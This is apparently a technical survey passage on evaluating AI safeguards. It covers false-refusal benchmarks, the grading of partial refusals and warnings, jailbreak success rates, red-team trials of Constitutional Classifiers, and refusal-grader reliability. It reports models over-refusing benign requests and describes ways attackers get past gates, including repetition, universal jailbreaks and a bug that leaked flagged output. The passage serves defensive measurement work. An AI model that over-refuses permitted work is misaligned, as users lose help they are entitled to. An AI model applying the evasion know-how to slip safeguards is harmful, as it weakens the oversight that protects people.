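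5. A final model checks that the surviving prompt is benign. If the prompt fails at either of the last two steps, the writer tries again with the feedback from the earlier attempts.

The resulting dataset has about 16,000 prompts in 44 categories. Most are for training models to refuse less, and about 1,100 form the test set. Human annotators chose test prompts that seemed sensitive but that a model could answer safely given enough context.

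Zhang and colleagues also ran the same group of models on several suites, which gives a rough comparison of difficulty:

| Suite | Benign prompts | Written by | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | People | 12.1% |
| OR-Bench | about 80,000 | Models | 6.2% |
| FalseReject | about 16,000 | Models | 40.5% |

FalseReject's high refusal rate is partly a product of step 4, which keeps only prompts that at least one model refused. The effect is strongest for the models that did the filtering. If five models each independently refuse 5% of the candidate prompts, at least one of them refuses about 23% of the candidates, and only those go into the suite. Each of the five then refuses about 22% of the finished suite, while a sixth model that independently refuses 5% of candidates still refuses only 5% of the suite. Real models tend to refuse the same prompts, so the gap would be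 smaller in practice, but it is still safer to leave the filtering models out of any ranking.

Zhang and colleagues tested 29 models on the FalseReject test set. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half of the prompts, while DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5%. Models trained to reason before answering were not reliably better, since o1 and QwQ did worse than the average model without such training. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores now mainly show how much models can differ on the same prompts.

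Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended XSTest's design to 12 types in the Exaggerated Safety Benchmark (XSB), which has 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones. Language models drafted the prompts, and people filtered and corrected them. Each prompt has a label, a type and a note of the words most likely to trigger a refusal. For several types, the unsafe prompts were made by changing safe ones as little as possible. For example, strangling "a tangled mess of Christmas lights" becomes strangling a person. A gate that reacts only to the word "strangle" will treat both prompts the same way and get one of them wrong.

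### Refusals over a longer conversation

Yuan and colleagues built a second suite, MS-XSB, to test whether models use context. It has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. Every prompt is safe within its scenario, but many would be unsafe on their own. In one scenario, a student on an ethics course wants academic arguments about controversial issues. Others involve games, translation tasks or magical worlds.

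The four models in the study refused far more here than on single prompts. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average compliance rate, just over 60%, although it had refused only 3.9% of the safe prompts in XSB. Qwen2-VL refused about 70%.

Some of these refusals may not be false, because the model may no longer have the scenario that makes the prompt safe. It receives the scenario only with the first prompt. From the second turn on, it gets the latest prompt and up to four of its most recent responses. By the twentieth turn, it must infer the scenario from responses 16 to 19, which may contain little about it if they were refusals. The test therefore measures false refusal and loss of context together. Chat products usually pass on much more of the conversation, so a tester evaluating one should give the gate everything it would receive in use.

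### Partial refusals, warnings and useless answers

Many responses are neither a full answer nor a plain refusal. A model may decline and then answer anyway, answer half the question, or give so many warnings that the answer is hard to find. Researchers differ in how they score these responses, which can change a model's results a great deal.

Suppose a model fully answers 80 of 100 benign prompts, partially answers 15 and refuses five outright. Yuan and colleagues would report 5% full refusals and 15% partial ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) classes partial refusals and overcautious answers as "pseudo-compliance" and counts them as failures, so it would report 80% compliance. Zhang and colleagues' useful safety rate counts a partial answer as a success if it engages with the question and avoids harmful content, so the model would score 95% if all 15 qualified.

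DeepSeek-R1's results on FalseReject show how much the measured refusal rate depends on the grading method. It refused about 12.5% of the prompts under yes-or-no grading, but only 0.3% of its responses were direct refusals under three-way grading. Nearly all the responses graded as refusals under the first method were graded as partial answers under the second.

Counting partial answers as successes makes sense for ambiguous prompts, where a good response may help with the innocent reading and leave out the dangerous one. But the useful safety rate also counts partial answers as successes on harmful prompts. A model that gave a cautious partial answer to every prompt would score 100% on both halves of the test without distinguishing between them. Publishing the three counts separately avoids this problem.

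Needless warnings are harder to count than refusals because the user still gets an answer. The training responses that Zhang and colleagues provide follow a template that covers the safe and unsafe readings of a question, answers the safe one, advises the user about the other and ends by urging caution. That is reasonable for an ambiguous question, but a model that learned to answer every sensitive question this way would have a very low refusal rate and still lecture a nurse who asked about doses. OpenAI checks for such warnings and says that its GPT-6 Astra model is less likely than earlier ones to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats".

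Counting refusals and warnings can miss answers that are safe but useless. For example, a model asked how to kill a Python process might explain that processes are an important part of an operating system. To catch such answers, a grader has to judge whether the user could now do the task, or compare the answer with one from the same model without the gate.

Fallback causes a similar problem, because a weaker model's answer can look like an ordinary success. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the coding tool Claude Code recorded a switch from Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 4.8 only in a separate log. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. A grader who read only the answers would have missed these false refusals.

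### Results by topic

An overall rate can hide a topic on which the gate fails most of the time. These are some of the results on safe prompts in XSB, with full and partial refusals added together:

| Type of safe prompt | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.3 | Qwen2-VL | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Historical events | 0% | 0% | 48% | 20% |
| Safe contexts, such as boxing | 16% | 16% | 44% | 36% |
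| Role play | 0% | 8.6% | 57.2% | 42.8% |
| Private details of fictional people | 24% | 16% | 52% | 80% |
| Average of all 12 types | 3.9% | 5.4% | 27.4% | 21.1% |

DeepSeek-Coder would define a nerve agent but balked at four out of five questions about the private details of invented characters. Its average of 21.1% describes neither case. (In their text, Yuan and colleagues give Qwen2-VL's overall refusal rate as 57.2%, but that figure matches its rate on role play alone, and the 12 types average 27.4%.)

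Separate results for each category also help reveal badly designed ones. One of the fictional privacy prompts asks for Harry Potter's social security number. A model that says it doesn't know the number is scored as a partial refusal, although that may be the only honest answer. Part of the high rate in this row therefore comes from the scoring. Each row also has only 25 or 35 prompts, so small differences between rows mean little.

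The more topics a suite covers, the more easily an average can hide a high false refusal rate on one of them. If a suite covers 16 topics equally and the overall false refusal rate is 0.34%, the rate could be as high as 5.4% on one topic and zero on the rest. If each topic is also split equally among seven languages, all the errors could fall on one topic in one language, where the gate would wrongly refuse about 38% of harmless requests.

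### Why the refusal rate on harmful prompts belongs beside it

A low false refusal rate may just mean that the gate refuses very little. The results for unsafe prompts in XSB show why a tester needs both figures:

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.9% | 81.3% | 77.4 points |
| Llama-3.3 | 5.4% | 83.8% | 78.4 points |
| Qwen2-VL | 27.4% | 90.9% | 63.5 points |

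Qwen2-VL has the worst score on safe prompts and the best on unsafe ones. It refuses 9.6 percentage points more of the unsafe prompts than DeepSeek-R1 but scores 23.5 points lower on the safe ones, so most of its extra caution affects safe prompts. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3 separate the two groups better, but they still respond at least in part to more than one in six unsafe prompts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that some of these are borderline cases, such as role play. They included the unsafe prompts only to check that the models were working normally.

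The safe and unsafe prompts should cover the same subjects at a similar level of difficulty. If the safe prompts are about mathematics and the unsafe ones are about bombs, a gate can do well on both just by recognising the subject.

The second figure is especially important when someone claims to have reduced false refusals. Kim and Kim fine-tuned language models on examples of how to turn down harmful requests. In one version, each example had a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" followed by an explanation. In another, they removed the stock phrase and kept the explanation. These are the results for one of the models, Mistral-7B:

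| | Stock phrase and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest safe prompts not fully answered | 51% | 25% |
| OKTest safe prompts not fully answered | 45% | 23% |
| AdvBench harmful prompts answered | 1% | 4% |
| MaliciousInstruct harmful prompts answered | 0% | 6% |

OKTest is another suite of hard benign prompts, while AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain plainly harmful requests. Removing the stock phrase halved the false refusals, but the model also answered a few more harmful requests, which the first two rows alone don't show. On four other safety suites that included jailbreaks, the two versions were about equally safe, so the change seems worthwhile for many purposes. F1 is little help here because Kim and Kim calculate it with compliance as the positive class, and its rise from 0.68 to 0.84 comes mostly from the fall in false refusals.

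By contrast, Anthropic says that its Claude Sonnet 5 model refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also wrongly refuses more legitimate ones.

### What developers report

AI developers publish the results of their own tests in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests with two sets of prompts, one benign but on sensitive subjects and the other harmful. Both sets covered the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran each set on the bare model through the programming interface (API), and again with the instructions the model receives on claude.ai.

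| Model | Benign refused, API | Benign refused, claude.ai | Harmful handled safely, API | Harmful handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Through the API, Fable 5.1 has the lowest false refusal rate in the table, 0%, but the highest rate of unsafe responses to harmful prompts, 5.33%. The instructions on claude.ai raise its false refusal rate to 0.34% and cut its unsafe responses to 0.47%. The other three models show the same pattern. A reader who saw only the 0% would miss the weaker result on harmful prompts and that a few instructions improved it with few added false refusals.

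The weaker result may be less serious than it looks. Anthropic says most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 comes from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model refused to name a dose but explained how to make an injection safer. The company grades such answers strictly, and many of those it marked as failures discouraged drug use.

The benign test counts prompts with which the model "declined to engage", so a heavily hedged or partial answer probably counts as a success. The results are not broken down by topic. With scores this close to zero, the test can show little further improvement. A harder set of benign prompts would reveal more about where these models still go wrong.

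Anthropic has since released two newer models, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the figures for 5.1 are one version old.

OpenAI and Google publish less detail. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on the GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 models on both measures in the chart mentioned earlier (helpfulness on legitimate requests and safe handling of harmful ones), but gives no figures in the text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card says the model has "low unjustified refusals" and gives safety scores as changes from the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. A change of one percentage point could mean a fall from 2% to 1% or from 31% to 30%, so readers can't tell how often the model refuses.

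These results can't support a ranking of the three companies, because each chose its own prompts and its own definition of a refusal.

### Why a test of the model says nothing about the classifier

Anthropic and OpenAI both ran these tests without the safeguards that surround their models in use. This is a sensible way to test the model itself, but a separate classifier has its own training, threshold and often policy, so it can block a request that the model would have answered.

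Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so the model's false refusal rate through the API is 0% under both names. But their users have different experiences, because Fable's classifiers block work in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos allows for approved users.

If either layer can stop a request, the false refusal rate of the whole system is at least the higher of the two layers' rates and at most their sum. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 0.3% of benign requests and the classifier wrongly blocks 2%. The combined rate is then between 2% and 2.3%, depending on how many benign requests both stop. If a tester knows only the model's rate, the combined rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 100%.

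Classifiers can reverse how models rank on false refusals. On benign prompts without classifiers, Fable 5.1 refuses less than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic ran a separate test with the classifiers on, using real cybersecurity sessions that a language model had judged purely defensive, such as fixing known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The two tests used different prompts, so their results don't contradict each other, but a security team choosing a model would care much more about the second.

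Outside testers had the same problem when they tried to measure how capable Fable 5 was. Some wanted to score the model alone, and others what a customer would get, including refusals and fallbacks. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, a flagged prompt sent through the API got a refusal, which the tester could retry on Opus 4.8 or score as a failure. A published score for Fable 5 could therefore include answers from Opus 4.8, or count the classifier's refusals as the model's mistakes.

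## How is the detection of attacks measured?

Testers measure how well a gate stops attacks by sending it harmful requests, many of them disguised, and counting how many fail. The count depends on what the testers accept as a failed attack, how many tries the attackers get, and whether the attackers could study this gate or wrote their prompts for a different system.

### Flagged, refused or useless

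A published figure for attack detection may measure how often the gate flagged the prompt, how often the system refused to answer, or how often the user got no useful harmful answer. The invented gate from the first section flagged 180 of 200 harmful prompts, and 12 of the 20 that passed got harmful answers. Suppose the model refused five of the other eight and answered three too vaguely to be useful.

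| What the tester counts | Attempts stopped | Attempts not stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The gate flags the prompt | 180 of 200 (90%) | 10% |
| The gate or the model refuses | 185 of 200 (92.5%) | 7.5% |
| The user gets no useful harmful answer | 188 of 200 (94%) | 6% |

All three rows describe the same 200 attempts. If the gate used fallback, the last row could be worse than the first, because a weaker model might give harmful answers to prompts the gate had flagged.

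*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured these stages separately for a range of published jailbreaks. Without a filter, one attack got harmful answers from the open model Mistral-7B on 98% of requests. The filter Llama Guard flagged 67% of the attack prompts and 81% of the answers, and 13% of attempts passed both checks. The attack success rate for the whole system was therefore between 11% and 13%. If the two checks' errors had been independent, only about 6% of attempts would have passed both, so attempts that passed one check were more likely to pass the other.

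An attack can pass the filters without producing a harmful answer. When Xin and colleagues ran the same attack on Llama-2, 35% of attempts passed both filters, but without any filter, only 17% produced harmful answers. Llama-2 usually refused, and an output filter has nothing to flag in a refusal.

They conclude that at least one of their six filters could detect nearly every attack. This evidence is weakened by the inclusion of PromptGuard, which also flagged every benign prompt in the test. OpenAI's o3 model, which they prompted to act as a filter, is a better example. It usually caught about 90% of attack prompts or more, and it flagged 14% of benign prompts on the same topics.

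Counting every response that isn't a refusal as a successful attack can greatly overstate how often attacks produce useful answers. Souly and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, criticised earlier researchers for counting any response without an explicit refusal as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when every response without a stock refusal phrase counted, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing. Its rank among the eight attacks fell from first to last. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses the researchers reviewed merely restated the request.

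Even when an attack gets a model to answer, the answer may be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then attacked them. Every attack got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

Someone estimating the harm an attacker could do needs to know how often attacks get useful answers. But that rate also depends on how much the model knows. A gate in front of a weak model may seem to stop most attacks because the model couldn't have helped anyway, and this protection disappears when the operator installs a better model. A tester comparing gates should therefore also report how often each one flags the attacks.

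### How many tries does the attacker get?

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try has the same independent chance p of success, then over K tries:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| Tries | If each try has a 1% chance | If each try has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |

If a gate stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will probably get through at least once. Raising the rate to 99.9% helps a great deal against an attacker who gives up after 100 tries, but one who makes 1,000 is about as likely to get through as someone who made 100 against the original gate.

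Real tries are rarely independent, and some questions get answered much more easily than others. Suppose the average success rate is 1% per try. If every question has a 1% chance, an attacker who tries each one 100 times will get answers to about 63% of them. If one question in 100 is always answered and the rest never are, the attacker will get answers to only 1%, however many times they try. The average is the same in both cases, so testers should also publish the rate for each question.

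In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested an open model under different settings. In most of them, a single try succeeded about 20% of the time. The share of questions with at least one success in 49 tries still varied widely across these settings, because some spread the successes over more questions.

They also criticise a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 tries per question and another scored 31% with only one. Over 392 independent tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better. An attack should at least succeed more often than repeating the plain request. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated plain harmful requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak, they got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of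 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with a similar number of tries, although the two studies used different graders.

Repetition can also reveal failures that a single test misses. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, and it refused them all. When they sent each request 100 times, every request got at least one response without a refusal phrase, and half got at least one that their stricter grader counted as a success. Some of these may be grading errors, which also become more likely with repetition. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one such error in 100 harmless responses.

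### Per attempt, per question or per attacker

Suppose ten people attack a gate, each making ten attempts at each of ten questions. Twenty of the 1,000 attempts produce harmful answers.

| Counted per | A success means | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | This try produced a harmful answer | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Question | At least one try by anyone worked | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Attacker | This person got at least one answer | 3 of 10 (30%) |
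| Attacker, stricter | This person got answers to most questions | 1 of 10 (10%) |

An operator could truthfully report any of these figures. Strictly, the attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, but researchers often use the same name for the share of questions answered at least once. To interpret the rate, readers need to know which one a paper reports and how many attempts it allowed.

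The rate per attempt is useful for comparing gates on identical prompts. The rate per question is more relevant if one leaked answer does the damage, and the strictest row is more relevant if a project needs many answers. Rates per attacker depend heavily on who took part. Adding 90 people who try once and give up would cut the 30% to about 3% without making the gate any safer.

### What fixed attack sets are for

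A fixed attack set lets testers run the same harmful requests against every gate. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides 510 harmful requests, 110 of which come with an image, and a standard procedure for running attacks with them. Earlier papers had used such different procedures that their results were hard to compare. Changing only the length at which testers cut off the model's answers could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes that length at 512 tokens. Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and found that no attack or defence worked well in every case.

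*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller but also stores the prompts that attackers produced, so other testers can replay them. It pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a benign one on the same topic. For example, a request for a fake charity's business plan is paired with a question about businesses that have illegally used donations. WildJailbreak (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) has about 262,000 examples and is mainly for training models. It includes benign prompts written in the style of attacks, which help to show whether a gate has learned to recognise harm or only the style of a jailbreak.

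These sets take little compute to run and are good for checking that an update hasn't broken an old protection. A gate that fails on them has a serious problem, since anyone can download the prompts. A good score is less informative, because the prompts' writers were usually attacking some other system, and the gate's developer may have trained on the same prompts or similar ones. For this reason, Chao and colleagues say that attacks developed on undefended models give only a lower bound on how often the worst attack would succeed.

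A fixed set of test attacks measures resistance to old attacks. A determined attacker will notice what a gate blocks and change the attack to get past it, which testers call an adaptive attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences it tested.

### Measuring what human attackers achieve

The most common adaptive test is red-teaming, in which a developer pays or invites people to attack its system. Attackers work in different ways and for different lengths of time, so a plain success rate is hard to interpret. Testers use several other measures:

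| Measure | Use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to first success | Estimates the effort a break takes | Depends on skill, and often on attackers' own records |
| Serious successes per thousand queries | Allows for different amounts of testing | Falls if attackers send many careless queries |
| Questions answered per strategy | Separates a lucky hit from a universal jailbreak | Depends on which questions the tester picked |
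| Detail compared with an unguarded model | Estimates what the attacker gained | Long, rambling answers can score well |

Cunningham and colleagues measure the vulnerability discovery rate, which is the number of serious successful attacks per thousand queries. They count an attack as serious if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The 13 serious attacks found in 695,000 queries, mentioned in the first section, give a rate of about 0.019 per thousand. Four of those 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions, and the attackers said they had spent 27 hours on average finding them.

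Measuring attackers' effort in hours can give a different result from measuring it in queries. Two later designs had almost the same discovery rate, about 0.009 per thousand queries, but attackers broke one of them in less time on average. Testers should report both measures, because a person who thinks for a day and sends ten queries adds many hours but few queries, while someone with a script can add many queries in little time.

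### The Constitutional Classifiers evaluation

The 2025 study by Sharma and colleagues is one of the most detailed public tests of a gate. It included a trial with human attackers and an automated test, and Anthropic followed it with a public challenge. These tests used different versions of the gate, different questions and different standards of success.

For the human trial, the researchers invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. The attackers tried to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and knew how the system was built. The researchers counted 183 people as active because they had sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on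 how many questions it answered, and $95,000 in total.

To grade attackers' answers, the researchers collected answers to the same questions from a model without safeguards. A language model turned these into a checklist of details for each question. An attacker's answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the unguarded model. For most of the programme, attackers learned which of their answers had passed and could then resubmit once. A real attacker without expert knowledge would not get this help.

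The researchers estimated the total effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that attackers reported. The estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The figure of more than 3,000 hours in the paper's summary is cautious because it reflects the low end of this interval, but the researchers warn that attackers may have overstated their hours.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best attacker answered six across all their reports. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the result.

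One report did seem to answer everything, but it relied on the software error described in the first section, which let text through after the classifier had flagged it. The researchers didn't count it as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair in a test of classifiers, but a test of the whole system should count it, because a real attacker would have kept the answers. The researchers also thought that many of the best reports had exploited the grading more than they had beaten the gate, which would make the attacks look more successful than they were.

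The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the researchers built a more practical version with a policy limited to chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 generated jailbreak attempts that used methods missing from the classifiers' training data. According to Anthropic, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 86% with trained refusals alone to 4.4%, or about 250 attempts, with the classifiers. In its summary, Anthropic cites 10,000 prompts, which presumably include some that resembled the training data. Nobody got answers to all ten of the test's questions with a single jailbreak method.

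The 4.4% can't be compared with the results of the human trial. It is a rate per attempt on a fixed set of attacks, and nobody revised an attack after seeing it fail. The standard for success was also lower, since an answer had to cover only a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, including at least two harmful ones.

The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues later mistakenly quote this 0.38-point increase as the refusal rate itself. Sharma and colleagues say the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions. When they applied the improved method to the policy from the human trial, which covers all four kinds of weapon, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of ordinary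 traffic. Much of the apparent fall from 44% to 0.38% may therefore come from the better method, but some probably comes from the narrower policy.

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants got it to answer all eight, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

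The success rate in the challenge depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Anthropic reports 339 participants, but this includes only people who got past at least one question. Four successes give a rate of 1.2% among those 339 and 0.03% among all 13,960 people who tried the challenge. Neither figure would reassure an operator much, because a universal jailbreak can spread to thousands of people once one person has found it.

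Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. However, a real attacker might have much longer than a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours, which is within the estimated range for the earlier trial, where nobody found a universal jailbreak. This shows that failing to find a universal jailbreak in a few thousand hours is poor evidence that none exists, though it doesn't show that the later gate was weaker, because the two systems and sets of questions differed.

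### What a red-team result can support

There is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them between companies, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is a useful starting point. The institute asks developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming. Evidence can then come from red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks. The institute also wants outsiders to gather or check the evidence, and developers to repeat the assessment regularly.

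Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the institute, show how to estimate risk from a red-team result in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. For each attacker, the developer plots hours spent against harmful requests fulfilled, grading each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model). The developer then uses a second model to estimate how many people would give up if misuse took that much longer. Suppose an unguarded AI would save an attacker 200 hours of work. The AI is no help if getting past the gate takes 300 hours, but the gate is almost no obstacle if the attacker can copy a published jailbreak in an hour.

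The estimate is only as good as the match between the test and real use. Clymer and colleagues set several conditions:

- The test questions represent what a real attacker would need to ask.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in use.
- The red team is more skilled on average than the attackers in question, has competitive resources and has good reason to try hard.
- The model behaves in the test as it does in use.

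Their example concerns novices with less than $30,000 to spend. Even a perfect result would therefore say little about a well-funded group of experts.

The human trial of the Constitutional Classifiers meets some of these conditions better than others. The attackers had unusually good access because they knew the design and got feedback on their answers. But they were paid once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded one, so they had little reason to seek a better answer, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The prototype was also stricter than any gate that customers would accept.

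Whether attackers find a jailbreak depends on their skill as well as the time they spend. Cunningham and colleagues report that paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for one of the team's later designs, but that experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that had relied on the first result would have been too confident in the design.

Realistic access also has to reflect account bans. Operators often ban accounts that keep triggering the gate, but banning red-teamers would interrupt the test. Clymer and colleagues suggest letting them continue, telling them when they would have been banned, and adding the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team can measure.

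Sharma and colleagues make a rougher estimate of what their result means for real harm. They assume a process with many steps and a 60% chance that the attacker gets a detailed answer at each, based on the best attacker's six out of ten. If ten steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten detailed answers is about 0.6%. But this treats the 60% as fixed. An attacker who can keep trying may raise it, and one with a universal jailbreak could get nearly every answer.

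A red-team result also goes out of date. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute expects people to find new ways around safeguards after release, and expects more people to try. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep paying for new jailbreaks, and strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes its limit. In their example, the developer allows itself a month to make these changes, so the evidence has to show that the system would stay safe for at least another month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

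## Can the labels and graders behind the scores be trusted?

Every score in the earlier sections depends on someone labelling each prompt benign or harmful, and on a grader then deciding whether the output was a refusal, a harmful answer or neither. Mistakes in either step can shift a score by more than the differences testers want to measure.

Label errors limit how well a gate can score. If 20 of 1,000 prompts labelled benign are really harmful under the policy, a perfect gate blocks those 20 and gets a false refusal rate of 2%, while a gate that blocks nothing gets 0%. These errors matter more as gates improve, and several of the Claude models described earlier already refused fewer than 1% of benign prompts.

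Grading is easy if a separate classifier blocks the request and the tester can read its decision in the logs. But a model's own refusal is ordinary text, which somebody has to interpret.

### Ways to detect a refusal

A keyword filter searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A refusal classifier is a model trained on responses that people have labelled. A model grader is a general language model given written instructions, often including a rubric. Testers usually check all three against human raters, who also disagree with one another.

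Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, checked this on 200 responses from 32 models to requests for toxin designs. Two people labelled each response, agreed on 90.5% of them and settled the rest by discussion. The final labels were 94 refusals and 106 answers, a refusal rate of 47%. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Refusals caught | Answers misread as refusals | Refusal rate it would report |
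|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 77.5% | 56.4% | 3.8% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 89.4% | 1.9% | 43% |
| Trained classifier | 90.0% | 92.6% | 12.3% | 50% |

The keyword filter missed 41 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. The trained classifier made more mistakes than GPT-4o but came closer to the true refusal rate, because the refusals it missed partly offset the responses it wrongly counted as refusals. The errors wouldn't offset each other this way on benign prompts, where there are few refusals to miss. If only 1% of responses were refusals and the error rates stayed the same, the trained classifier would report a refusal rate of about 13%, the keyword filter 4.3% and GPT-4o 2.8%. Testers should therefore pay most attention to the kind of error their test will produce most often.

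Keyword filters do better on some test suites. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of responses to XSTest, compared with 96.3% for the trained classifier WildGuard.

Filters typically make two opposite mistakes. *sudoLLM* (2025) gives the example of a filter that counts a medical answer as a refusal because it begins "I am sorry to hear", even though it then offers advice. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a filter counting nonsense as compliance. A filter would also be a poor test of Kim and Kim's removal of the stock phrase from their training examples, because it would record fewer refusals even if the model declined just as often.

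A harm classifier cannot replace a refusal detector, because refusing a benign question and answering it helpfully are both safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared the harm classifier LlamaGuard-3 with phrase matching, a refusal detector, on fine-tuned Gemma models. LlamaGuard-3 usually reported fewer false refusals.

Model graders may also refuse to evaluate a sensitive exchange. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) therefore used a keyword filter, followed by human review of the responses.

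### The same outputs under different graders

Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* release uses phrase matching to grade 26 models' responses to 150 benign and 150 toxic prompts. If phrase matching misses a refusal, the model gains a point on a benign prompt and loses one on a toxic prompt. The headline score is the share of all 300 prompts handled correctly, so it doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. Llama-2-70B scores 0.5, as would a model that refused everything. The lab published the raw responses, so other people can regrade them.

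Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, show how much regrading can change. They compared five methods of making the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B safe without too many false refusals, and reported compliance according to a keyword filter, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The keyword figures match those in their main results, so all three graders appear to have scored the same outputs. These are the compliance rates on OKTest's 300 hard benign prompts:

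| Method | Keyword filter | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL (standard safety training) | 75% | 84% | 76% |
| STL-aug (adds benign prompts that look harmful) | 76% | 86% | 79% |
| Surgical (edits activations) | 78% | 74% | 90% |
| SCANS (edits activations) | 84% | 86% | 89% |
| DCR (the researchers' own method) | 86% | 94% | 94% |

Surgical ranks third, last or second, depending on the grader. The GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 results for it differ by 16 percentage points, or about 48 prompts. On XSTest, Surgical beats standard training when graded by the keyword filter or GPT-5.1, but not when graded by GPT-4o.

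The main conclusion holds, since DCR produces more compliance than standard training on all five suites, whichever grader is used. It is less clear that DCR is the best method. On the PHTest suite, SCANS scores one point higher than DCR with the keyword filter but lower with both model graders. Lu and colleagues also say that two safety graders rank the methods consistently, but STL-aug beats Surgical by one point with one grader and loses by one point with the other.

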